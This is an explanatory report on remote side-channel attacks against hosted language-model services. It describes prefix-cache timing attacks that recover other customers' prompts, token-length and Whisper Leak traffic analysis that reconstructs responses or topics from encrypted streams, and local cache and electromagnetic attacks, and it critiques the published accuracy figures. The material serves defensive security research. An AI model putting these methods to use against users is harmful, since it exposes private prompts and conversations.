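# Remote side-channel attacks on cloud-hosted machine learning services

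## What is a side channel, and how does a cloud service run a language model?

A side channel is a measurable property of a system, such as time or size, that unintentionally depends on secret data. In a remote side-channel attack on a machine learning service, an attacker uses such properties to learn about the service or its users without opening the victim's files or messages. The attacker may record encrypted traffic on the network path, send requests as an ordinary customer, or run a program on the same hardware as the victim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are attractive targets because people type medical and legal questions into them and providers run them on equipment that many customers share.

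TechTarget's *What is a side-channel attack?* gives the everyday example of finding out where somebody has driven by taking measurements of the car instead of following it. If the odometer went up by 40 km on a round trip, the driver went no further than 20 km from home. The classic computing example is a password check that compares a guess with the real password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure that difference can find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses, while blind guessing might take 209 billion.

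The definition in *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. Measuring power or sound usually requires an instrument near the machine. Remote attacks rely mostly on timing and message size because an attacker can observe both over a network.

A side-channel attacker has to infer the secret from its traces, and so will sometimes be wrong. In a covert channel, two parties cooperate. Under the definition in NIST's *covert timing channel*, one party varies its own use of a resource so that the other sees response times change. In a fault attack, the attacker changes data. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in memory and made one customer's request read stored results that belonged to another's. In a break-in, the attacker reads the data directly, for instance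 with a stolen password.

### The path of a request

When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the app encrypts the text with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, and sends it to the provider. A front-end server decrypts the text and splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes as single units. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able".

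A large service runs many copies of the model, called instances. Each instance runs on one or more GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and a router sends each request to one instance. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the router in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, as of August 2025. The router gave each instance four points for every waiting request and one for every running request, then chose the instance with the lowest total. Other routers give priority to the instance that handled the earlier turns of the same conversation, because it may still hold results that the new turn can reuse.

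The request joins a queue at the instance. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ), where μ is the number of requests the instance can complete per second and ρ is the fraction of time it is busy. If an instance can complete one request per second, the average wait is one second when it is busy half the time and nine seconds when it is busy 90% of the time.

Real queues matter well before that point. In *Vesta*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed two one-hour recordings of traffic from AI agents on a small cluster, sending every turn of a session to the same instance. They measured the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the response. Waiting made up 25% of that delay when the cluster was 29% busy, and 49% when it was 45% busy. Anyone who times a response is therefore also timing other people's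 traffic, which interferes with some attacks and is what others are trying to measure.

Once the request leaves the queue, the engine processes it in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) explains that prefill is limited by the speed of arithmetic and decode by the speed of reading memory. Some services run the two phases on separate groups of machines and copy the intermediate results between them.

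The engine turns each new token back into text. With streaming, the service encrypts and sends each piece as the model generates it, so the user can start reading right away. An on-path observer, someone who can record the encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt or change it, sees one request to the service and a series of small messages in return.

### How the engine saves money

A language model chooses its next token by comparing the current position with all the earlier ones. To do this, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which is compared with later positions, and a value, which is used at those positions when the match is strong. A token's keys and values do not change as the text after it grows, so the engine stores them in the KV cache instead of processing the entire text again for every new token. The comparison work in one decode step then grows in proportion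 to the length of the text, while in prefill it grows with the square of the length.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. vLLM stores it in blocks of 16 tokens, and Gordic gives the size of a block in one layer as 2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number). The 2 stands for key and value, and the heads are parallel copies of the comparison. For a model with 8 heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, a block takes 64 KB per layer. With 32 layers, 16 tokens take 2 MB and a prompt of 64,000 tokens takes about 8 GB. Zou and colleagues put the figure at 10 GB for a request of that length to Tencent's Hy3 model. Small blocks reduce waste because the engine doesn't have to reserve one long stretch of memory for an answer of unknown length, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* puts the remaining waste at under 4% in most cases. Blocks that don't fit on the GPU can move to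 host memory, the ordinary memory of the server, and other servers in the cluster may fetch them from there.

Prefix caching keeps the KV cache blocks from a request after it ends and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. A coding agent resends its whole history at every turn, so each prompt starts with the previous one. In the production trace that Zou and colleagues analysed, 80.6% of requests could reuse cached results for at least 90% of their prompt, while 8.3% could do so for less than 5%. On a cache hit, the server skips prefill for the shared text and responds sooner than on a miss, when it has to compute those results. If customers share a cache, this timing difference can reveal what another customer has sent.

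Batching, which means running several users' requests through the model together, reduces a different overhead, the time spent reading the model from memory. *GAUSS* (2026) describes how a single decode step has to read the entire model to produce one token. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, which a GPU that reads 2,000 GB per second can read in 8 milliseconds. A lone user therefore gets at most 125 tokens per second. If 50 users share the step, the GPU reads the parameters once for all of them and produces up to 6,250 tokens per second in total. The gain tapers off once arithmetic, or reading the users' own KV caches, becomes the bottleneck. Each user then also waits a little longer for each token, so the speed of one person's answer depends on who else is in the batch.

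Early engines processed requests in fixed batches and waited for the slowest request in each batch to finish. A system called Orca introduced continuous batching, which engines now use and which lets requests join or leave after every step. A step is one pass through the model, and the engine decides what to include before each one. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten mainstream engines and found that all ten schedule in steps and by default admit waiting requests in order of arrival. Most engines cap the number of tokens in a step, with defaults between 768 and 16,384. Based on their code, these schedulers do not idle while there is work waiting.

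On one common GPU, vLLM's default budget is 2,048 tokens per step. If 48 requests are already in decode, they go first, at one token each, which leaves 2,000 tokens. A new prompt A of 1,500 tokens fits whole. Prompt B, next in line with 1,200 tokens, gets the last 500 places, and its other 700 tokens run in the following step. Engines split long prompts this way so that one prompt cannot stall decode for other requests. A's sender receives a first token at the end of the first step, and B's sender at the end of the second. If A had been 700 tokens shorter, B would have fitted too, and its sender, who knows nothing about A, would have received a first token one step earlier.

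Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This generates predictable text faster than surprising text, so the speed of a response reveals some information about its content.

### What tenants share

A tenant is a customer whose work runs on equipment or software shared with other customers. Requests from a hosted model's tenants arrive through the same network entry and front-end servers. One scheduler orders the requests and packs them into the same steps on the same GPU, and their KV blocks are stored side by side in GPU and host memory. The provider decides whether one tenant may reuse another's blocks. In vLLM, a request can carry a cache salt, a value mixed into the cache keys so that only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks.

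Other tenants rent part of a machine and run their own software. Their programs may compete with the victim's for the GPU, the processor and the host memory, even though these tenants have no requests in the victim's queue. Wang and colleagues note that tenants who have no reason to trust one another may share physical hardware.

### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides what a message contains and leaves its length almost untouched. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, an attack that guesses the topic of a conversation from encrypted traffic, write the rule as

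size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the ciphertext is the encrypted message, the plaintext is the original and C is a small constant. TLS sends data in units called records. According to IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), the internet standard for TLS 1.3, the length of an encrypted record is the length of the content, plus any padding, plus one byte for the content type, plus whatever the cipher adds. AES-GCM, a common cipher, adds 16 bytes. Without padding, C is then 17. The record's header, which travels unencrypted, includes the total.

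Suppose a service streams one token per record and wraps each token in 60 bytes of fixed formatting. The token " yes", with its leading space, takes 4 bytes and produces an 81-byte record. The token " certainly" takes 10 bytes and produces an 87-byte record. An observer without the key can subtract one record size from the other and learn that the second token is six letters longer than the first. The observer doesn't need to know C, because it cancels in the subtraction. The observer also sees when each record passes.

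In the TLS standard, the IETF states that TLS is susceptible to attacks based on the length and timing of encrypted packets and that it provides no specific defence against them. TLS lets a sender pad records with zeros but leaves the amount of padding to the application. The IETF warns that robust defences will probably add delay and traffic. Software support has also been patchy. The TLS code in the Linux kernel, for example, had no support for padding of this kind when Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*, proposed adding random padding in March 2026.

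### How to score an attack

In a hypothetical trial, an eavesdropper tries to pick out conversations about one illness from encrypted traffic. The attack flags 90 of the 100 conversations about the illness and 10 of the 1,000 about other things.

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of targets that the attack flags, here 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 0.01. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The table gives these measures for the trial and for the same attack on a network where conversations about the illness are rare.

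| Measure | Calculation | Trial: 100 targets, 1,000 others | Network: 100 targets, 1,000,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall) | flagged targets ÷ all targets | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | flagged others ÷ all others | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 | 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 |
| Precision | flagged targets ÷ everything flagged | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | 90 ÷ 10,090 = 0.009 |
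| Advantage | true-positive rate − false-positive rate | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Only precision changes. It falls to about 0.009, because a 1% false-positive rate across a million unrelated conversations produces 10,000 false alarms alongside the 90 correct flags. With r other conversations for every target, precision equals TPR ÷ (TPR + r × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. To restore a precision of 0.90 at r = 10,000, the attacker would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.001%.

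An attacker can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer conversations. Most attacks give each conversation a score, and the attacker chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as a yes. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but lowers recall. To summarize all cut-offs in one number, researchers use the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. This area is the probability that a random target scores higher than a random non-target, so guessing gives 0.5. If two targets score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-targets score 0.7 and 0.2, the target scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the area is 0.75.

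The area under the precision-recall curve uses precision instead of the false-positive rate. In the same example, the highest score belongs to a target, so precision is 1 when the attack has found half the targets. It finds the other target on its third flag, when precision is 2/3. The area is the average of these two values, 0.83. Guessing gives an area roughly equal to the share of targets in the data, which is 0.5 here but would be 0.0001 if one conversation in 10,000 were a target. The area therefore means little unless the share of targets is known. McDonald and Bar Or report areas above 98% for most of the 28 models they tested, on data where guessing would score around 50%.

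They also projected precision for traffic with 10,000 other conversations per target, and got 100% precision for 17 of the models, at 5 to 20% recall. But their data included only 11,716 unrelated questions. Even if all of these had served as test cases without a single false alarm, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate would be about 3 in 11,716, or about 2.6 false alarms per target at that ratio. Precision at 20% recall could then be as low as 7%. The true precision may well be much higher, but the sample is too small to establish that.

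Studies of shared caches tend to address the narrower question of whether a given text is in the cache. Sun and Xiao measure their attack's success by its advantage. If "cached" and "not cached" are equally likely, an advantage of 0.98 means 99 right answers in 100, and an advantage of 0.1 means 55. An attack that always answers "cached" has true-positive and false-positive rates of 1, so its advantage is 0. Even an accurate attack can produce mostly false hits when few of the candidate texts are cached. If an attacker with a true-positive rate of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 tries 10,000 texts, only one of which is cached, they should expect about 100 false hits along with the true one.

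## How does a remote attack differ from a local one, and what does sharing add?

A local attack requires access to the victim's own machine, either to run a program on it or to place a probe next to it, while a remote attack does not. Some of the hardware literature uses "remote" more broadly. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) applies it to any attack that works through software without physical contact, which would include spyware on the victim's laptop. In this report, spyware counts as local. A program that a stranger runs on a rented share of a cloud server the victim also uses counts as remote, because the stranger never had access to anything belonging to the victim.

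### The three remote positions

An on-path observer sits between the user and the service. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) lists a malicious internet provider, someone who has broken into a router, and someone with a device on the same wireless network as possible observers. The observer sends nothing to the service during the attack, but usually sends it their own prompts beforehand to learn what the traffic looks like. The paper's simplest test, which identifies which of two known prompts a user has sent, took about 100 practice queries.

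A remote attacker needs only an ordinary customer account and a way to time the first token of each response and the gaps between later tokens. *Mirage* (2026), a proposed defence for shared prefix caches, assumes that such an attacker can also send filler requests to push older entries out of the cache, but can't read other customers' prompts or the cached data. The basic attack is to guess a text, send it, and see whether the response starts early. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this can work entirely through a black-box API, which accepts requests from a customer's software without revealing how the service works inside. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), Song, Pang and colleagues needed about 111 requests per recovered token over a local network.

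The observer can often tell whose traffic it is from the network address but has to infer its content, while the customer who gets a cache hit knows the text, having typed it in, but not who else sent it.

A co-located program runs on a rented share of the machine that runs the victim's model, and measures how much the victim's work slows the program down. This can give much finer measurements than those taken over a network connection, but the attacker first has to get onto the right machine.

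### Reading tokens from the victim's processor

The best-developed local attacks on language models use the processor cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data. It is unrelated to the KV cache. One program can't read another's data in the processor cache, but it can work out which parts of the cache the other program has used by timing its own memory accesses.

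*Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) describes an attack on the embedding table, where a model looks up a row of numbers for each token. The attacker's program and the victim's must share the memory that holds this table. Using a technique called Flush+Reload, the attacker's program removes a row from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to read the row again. Reading took about 370 processor cycles if the row was not in the cache and about 100 if it was back, which suggests that the victim's model had just used it.

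A vocabulary can contain 128,000 tokens, and the program can only check them one at a time. If its watch list is long, the cache has often dropped a row before the program checks it again, but a short list misses most of the vocabulary. Adiletta and Sunar got the best results with around 200 tokens. On plain English, they recovered up to 40% of the tokens from a single response. That probably overstates what an eavesdropper would learn, because their watch list came from the most frequent words in film dialogue, such as "and" and "the".

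API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, were easier to recover. The keys in the experiment were random digits and letters, which split into a limited set of tokens, so a short list covers more of those tokens. The attack recovered 80 to 90% of a key in one go. To recover the complete key, it needed 18 exchanges containing the key with a list of 200 tokens, and nine with a list of 400.

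*I Know What You Said* (2025) exploits the same kind of lookup and recovers tokens from the prompt as well as the response. The prompt's tokens come out in scrambled order because prefill processes them in parallel.

Both attacks depend on how the victim has set up the model. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) point out that the first requires a non-default way of sharing memory between processor and GPU, and that the second fails when the embedding table stays on the GPU. They attacked a later step, in which the processor looks up each output token's number in a table to turn it back into text. Nearly every local installation does this lookup in ordinary memory.

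The spying program first monitors the shared program code for the lookup to detect when it runs. In a test with 1.2 million lookups, this caught 97.7% of them with no false alarms. The program then uses Prime+Probe: it fills the cache with its own data and checks which parts the victim's lookup has displaced. This needs no shared data, but it is very imprecise. The cache has only 64 compartments, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 500 tokens fall into each. A classifier correctly identified the token from a single measurement less than 1% of the time.

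Weiss and colleagues got around this by treating the measurements as a cipher. They sorted the measurements into 64 groups, replaced each one with its group's symbol, and trained a language model to translate the strings of symbols into English. The attacker first has to prepare by querying the victim's running model, which took either 250 specially designed queries (about six minutes) or around 7,650 ordinary-looking ones (about three hours).

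On a set of general chatbot conversations, another language model rated 26 to 62% of the reconstructed openings and 57 to 87% of the full responses as having the same meaning as the original. Its ratings were lenient, and accepted a sentence about "cyanobacteria and fungi" as a match for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. By a stricter measure of similarity, at most 45% of openings and 58% of full responses were very close to the original.

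Most of these tests also used measurements that the researchers had recorded token by token and matched to existing texts. On a live AI agent, OpenClaw, success on openings fell from 62% in the comparable lab setting to 30%. That is still a serious leak for a program with no special privileges, but the program must run on the same physical core as the victim's model, using a feature that lets one core run two programs at once. Turning that feature off blocks the attack but can reduce the machine's performance by 25 to 35%.

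### Probes and antennas

A physical attacker measures the power a chip draws or the electromagnetic field around it. Both vary with the data the chip is processing.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a small magnetic probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while it ran a model with 1 billion parameters. They had the model output one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "HIV", and recorded the magnetic field while the model computed the scores for its next token. Their classifier identified the correct word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

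The researchers worked under favourable conditions. They recorded 120,750 traces, fixed the processor's clock speed, modified the software to signal when the relevant computation began and, for this test, used the same template for every prompt. A second version of the attack ranked the entire vocabulary. For words it had not trained on, it placed the right token among the top 100 candidates in 67% of cases but never in the top five, which is enough to suggest a topic but not to read a sentence.

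Distance makes an attack much harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used an antenna to pick up emissions from a consumer GPU 100 cm away, through glass. They sought the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than its users' text. After 2 million traces, and assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights, they could rank the correct value of the eighth near the top of 5,106 candidates. They describe the leak as real but not yet practical to exploit. They could also tell, without such effort, how many tokens the model had generated.

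### How the positions compare

| Attacker | Access needed | Signal | Main noise | Tries | Who is in reach | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-path observer | A point on the user's network path | Sizes and times of encrypted messages | Network delay, load on the service | One recording per conversation, after practice queries | Everyone whose traffic passes that point | Low |
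| Ordinary customer | An account | Response times of own requests | Queueing, batching, network delay | Often many per guess | Customers who share a cache with the attacker | Medium: the provider can log every request |
| Co-located program | A rented share of the same machine | Slowdowns in shared hardware | Other tenants' programs | Continuous measurement | Tenants on that machine | Medium: the provider can monitor hardware use |
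| Program on the victim's own machine | A way to run software there | Processor-cache timing | Other programs, tokens that look alike | One response, after hundreds of practice queries or more | One machine | Depends on the owner's security software |
| Physical probe | Presence at the device | Power or electromagnetic field | Clock changes, other activity on the chip | Hundreds of practice traces per word | One device | High while the probe is in place |

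The last column is a judgement based on what each attacker has to do. Mohammadi and colleagues describe passive attacks as typically stealthy and say active ones often leave traces. An attacker who only listens to the network is the clearest passive case. A customer who sends thousands of near-identical prompts is easier to spot, at least if the provider looks for this pattern.

The table also shows that remote attacks can reach many more users than local ones, although their measurements are usually worse. An attacker with a probe gets excellent data about one device but has to start again for the next, whereas an observer at an internet provider can apply the same trained classifier to thousands of users.

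### Why language models can be timed over the internet

Song and colleagues cite two remote timing attacks that predate chatbots, NetCAT and NetSpectre, which measured processor caches across a network. Such attacks are hard because the timing differences are small. Carlini and Nasr contrast the microsecond gaps in classical attacks with the time a language model takes to generate one token, which is often a fraction of a second.

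What counts is the size of the gap compared with the noise. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) expresses this as

d = (average time for a miss − average time for a hit) ÷ s

where s is the spread of the measurements. When d is close to zero, the two sets of times overlap heavily and a single measurement is almost worthless. The attacker can then try averaging. The average of n independent measurements has a spread of s/√n, so the noise shrinks to the size of the gap after about 1/d² measurements. A confident answer takes several times more.

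Suppose that delays on an internet connection vary by 5 milliseconds. The table applies the formula to five gaps.

| Cause of the gap | Size of the gap | Measurements until noise equals the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data in or out of the processor cache | 0.00009 ms | 3 billion |
| One cached token, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.045 ms | 12,000 |
| One cached token, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.45 ms | 120 |
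| One extra decode step, 8-billion-parameter model | 8 ms | 1 |
| 1,000 cached tokens, 7-billion-parameter model | 45 ms | 1 |

The first row uses the 270-cycle gap from *Spill The Beans* and assumes a 3 GHz processor. The figures for cached tokens follow a calculation by Song and colleagues. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each prompt token, so one with 7 billion parameters needs 14 billion operations per token. A GPU that performs 312 trillion operations per second takes at least 0.045 milliseconds to do this, while loading the stored result takes well under a thousandth of a millisecond. The decode step uses the earlier example of a GPU that needs 8 milliseconds to read the whole model. When a guess is rejected in speculative decoding, the engine needs another pass through the model to produce the same text.

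An attacker can therefore detect a long shared prompt or a rejected guess in a single try, but mostly can't detect a single cached token that way. Tests on commercial services fit this. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent 5,000-token prompts from California in September and October 2024 and could distinguish cache hits from misses on several services. Their accuracy fell towards chance when they shortened the matching text, and in preliminary experiments they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token.

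Averaging also works less well in practice than in the formula. An on-path observer gets only one recording of a given conversation. A customer who repeats a guess may find it in the cache only because their own first attempt put it there, so they have to clear it before each new measurement. The spread also changes as other customers start and stop using the service, so measurements taken a minute apart may not be comparable.

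### Which leaks come from distance and which from sharing

Even if a provider gave every customer a separate machine, someone on the network path would still see a series of encrypted messages, with lengths that depend on the text and pauses that depend on how hard it was to generate. Topic-guessing attacks such as Whisper Leak should work at least as well as they do on shared machines, because no other customers would disturb the timing. These attacks are a form of traffic analysis, which is possible because the user reaches the model over a network and the service streams its answers.

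Cache hits on other people's prompts and slowdowns caused by another tenant's work happen only because tenants share equipment or software. Both would disappear if each tenant had a separate machine.

On a shared service, a token may arrive late because a guessed token in the victim's own response was rejected, which reveals something about the victim's text, or because a stranger sent a long prompt at the same moment, which doesn't. People often confuse these two causes because both affect timing.

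The distinction matters most for defences, because a defence against one kind of attack may not stop the other. Padding every message to the same length does nothing about a customer who times their own requests. A cache salt stops customers from hitting each other's entries but doesn't hide message lengths. *Mirage* covers only the timing of prefix caches and explicitly excludes leaks through token counts and hardware.

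Some leaks fit neither group. Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, reused cached results for prompts that began alike but ended differently. A model can do this only if it processes each token without looking at later ones, a design known as decoder-only. OpenAI hadn't published that the model had this design. A customer could have found it out using only their own prompts, so separating customers would not have kept it secret.

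Moving the model to one's own computer removes both the network traffic and the other customers sharing the hardware, which forces an attacker to get at that particular computer. Side channels remain, as the attacks by Weiss and colleagues and by Alhalawani and colleagues show.

### From renting next door to sharing an engine

For most of the history of cloud computing, an attacker who wanted to exploit sharing first had to get onto the same physical computer as the target, which is called co-location. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that this was possible on Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines. Each virtual machine uses a share of a physical computer but behaves like a separate one. The researchers mapped the service's internal network to estimate where a target was running, then started new virtual machines until one ran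 on the same hardware. Clouds have since become much larger and providers have changed how they separate customers' networks, so the 2009 result doesn't show how likely the method is to work today.

Researchers later used the same kind of sharing to attack neural networks, at first mostly to learn the model's design. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and the number and size of the multiplications depend on its layers. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) monitored a shared processor cache to count the multiplications and estimate the matrices' dimensions. For VGG, a well-known image-recognition network, this cut the number of possible designs from more than 10^35 to 16. The attacker's program still had to run on the same processor as the victim's.

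Customers of a hosted language model send their prompts to the same address, and the provider's router places them on the same engines, where they may share a cache. An attacker therefore doesn't have to arrange to share an engine with the victim. Song and colleagues describe two versions of this attack. In one, attacker and victim are both customers of a model's API, and the attacker tries to recover the hidden instructions that the victim has written for an app. In the other, both are users of the same app, such as one that summarizes documents. Giving each account its own cache would not separate the users in the second case, because an app usually sends all its users' requests under the developer's single account.

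An attacker's request may still go to an instance of the model that has never processed the victim's prompt. On most of the services where Gu and colleagues detected caching, the "victim" account had to send its prompt only once. On two, they detected it only after the account had sent the prompt 25 times, possibly because the router was spreading requests over servers with separate caches. An attacker can't make a real victim repeat a prompt, but a popular app sends the same instructions at the start of every conversation.

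### Use outside research

All the attacks described here are researchers' experiments, which show that the channels exist but not whether criminals or governments have used them. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models as a reason to worry about theft. However, they note that no definitive evidence has confirmed the suspicion, and they don't connect the case to a side channel.

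Providers have nevertheless treated some of the findings as real vulnerabilities. Carlini and Nasr reported their attack to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic that April. In October 2024, Gu and colleagues notified the providers whose services they had found to use caching, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations.

Gu and colleagues were more sceptical about recovering whole prompts token by token. They considered the attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to be a real-world threat at the time, because it ran without internet delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect, and had to keep clearing the cache. These objections don't apply to someone checking whether a known long document is in a shared cache, or to an observer on the network. The observer would also be the hardest to catch, since listening to traffic leaves nothing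 in the provider's logs.

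## What can an eavesdropper learn from an encrypted response?

An eavesdropper on the network path can see the size of each encrypted message in a response and the time it passed. Researchers have used this information to guess a response's text, its topic, the model that wrote it and, for AI agents, the user's line of work. The accuracy of these guesses depends heavily on what the eavesdropper already knows and on how rare the conversations of interest are.

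### Turning token lengths into text

In early 2024, many chatbots sent each token as soon as the model had generated it, without padding, so an eavesdropper could work out the token's length from the packet's size. Cloudflare's post *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from a response about Portugal. The packet carrying the token "Port" was 95 bytes long, and the next, carrying "ug", was 93. Subtracting the 91 bytes of fixed wrapping gives token lengths of four and two letters. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot instead repeated the whole response so far in every message, so an eavesdropper had to subtract each message's size from the next one's.

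Many different sentences can fit the same list of lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the first gap takes a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes almost 800,000 possible sentences. Nobody would write most of them, so the researchers trained language models to translate lengths into likely English. The local attack in *Detokenization Leaks* later used the same idea.

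The researchers first cut the list of token lengths into pieces of roughly a sentence. They made the cuts at tokens one character long. These are almost certainly punctuation, because even the word "a" normally comes with a space in front. Chatbots tend to open with stock phrases, so one model guessed only the text of the first piece. A second model guessed each later piece, using the previous guess as context. Each model made several guesses and kept the one it rated most probable. Training used more than half a million GPT-4 responses and took about 12 days on one type of workstation GPU.

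The success rates differ between versions of the paper. The preprint that Weiss and colleagues released in March 2024 reports accurately reconstructing 29% of responses and inferring the topic of 55%. The final version, from August 2024, reports 27% and 53%, and its detailed results show that these figures cover only the first piece of each response. For whole responses, the rate of accurate reconstruction was 9% and the topic rate was 38%.

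The test used to measure the topic rate was also lenient. A guess counted as a success if its similarity to the original was above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose after 100 people had judged a sample of 50 sentences. In one success, the original sentence was about alcohol harming the liver, but the guess was about alcohol harming sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation was about drinking but got the medical problem wrong.

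The attack's success depended heavily on its training data. When Weiss and colleagues tried topics outside that data, success on the first piece of a response fell from 53% to 28%. With a model trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's responses, the rate was 5%. On traffic from four live services, the rate ranged from 18% to 53%. The lowest figure was for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The attack also worked on Copilot, at 30 to 41%, although its models were trained only on GPT-4's responses.

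Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the eavesdropper can't check a guess against the real text, and a wrong guess can read as smoothly as a right one.

### Whisper Leak: recognising one topic

Whisper Leak avoids much of this difficulty by detecting a topic instead of recovering words. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to decide whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering.

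The researchers had a language model write 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, from "Is money laundering illegal?" to "Is it a no-no to launder money?". They sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, which they sent once each. They added random spaces to make every query unique, so that cached results would not distort the timings, and recorded the traffic on rented cloud machines. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in wordings that were not in their training data.

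The researchers compared three kinds of classifier: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order; and DistilBERT, a small language model. They adapted DistilBERT by sorting the sizes and the gaps into 50 ranges each and treating every range as a word. They ran each classifier on sizes alone, on timings alone and on both.

The table shows selected results. Each score is the highest area under the precision-recall curve that any of the three classifiers achieved, and guessing would score about 50%. The last column is the projected precision when there are 10,000 other conversations for every target.

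| Model and host | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Timings only | Best overall | Projected precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 1 | 90.1% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 0.4% |
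| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 0.1% |

The best score was at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. According to the paper's text, all 17 scored above 98%, but four of them are between 97% and 98% in its results.

Sizes revealed more than timings. Averaged over the 28 models, the LSTM scored 89% from sizes alone and 71% from timings alone. (The paper reports an average of 97% for sizes, which doesn't match the individual scores.) Sizes probably work so well because answers to the same question tend to start the same way. If most answers open with "Yes, money laundering is illegal" and each word is one token, the lengths 3, 1, 6, 11, 3 and 8 are a strong clue.

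Timings mattered more where a service grouped tokens. For Claude 3 Haiku, sizes and timings each scored 80% alone, and together they scored 91%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, timings scored higher than sizes.

In a larger test on GPT-4o, with 121,111 recorded conversations, the attack's three classifiers all scored higher as they trained on more of the data. Making the model's answers more random had no statistically significant effect.

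### What "100% precision" means

If the projection to 10,000 other conversations per target held, an internet provider could search everyone's traffic for one topic without false positives. But as calculated earlier, precision at 20% recall could be as low as 7% even if the test had used all 11,716 unrelated questions. The actual test set was smaller, and its size can be worked out from the cases where precision was below 100%.

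Rearranging the formula for precision gives

false-positive rate = recall × (1/precision − 1) ÷ 10,000

Four models have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall. By the formula, this is a false-positive rate of 0.000426, or one false alarm in about 2,346 conversations. Two other recurring values, 3.8% and 2.8%, correspond to about three and four false alarms in the same number of conversations. A fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions is 2,343, so the test set almost certainly contained a fifth of them, the same share as for the target phrasings.

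A precision of 100% therefore means no false alarms in about 2,340 unrelated conversations. The 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is then about 3 in 2,343, or 0.13%, because at that rate a sample this size would have about a 5% chance of containing no false alarms.

At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 12.8 false alarms. With 20% recall, the attack finds 0.2 of a target conversation for each one present, and precision is

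0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 12.8) = 1.5%

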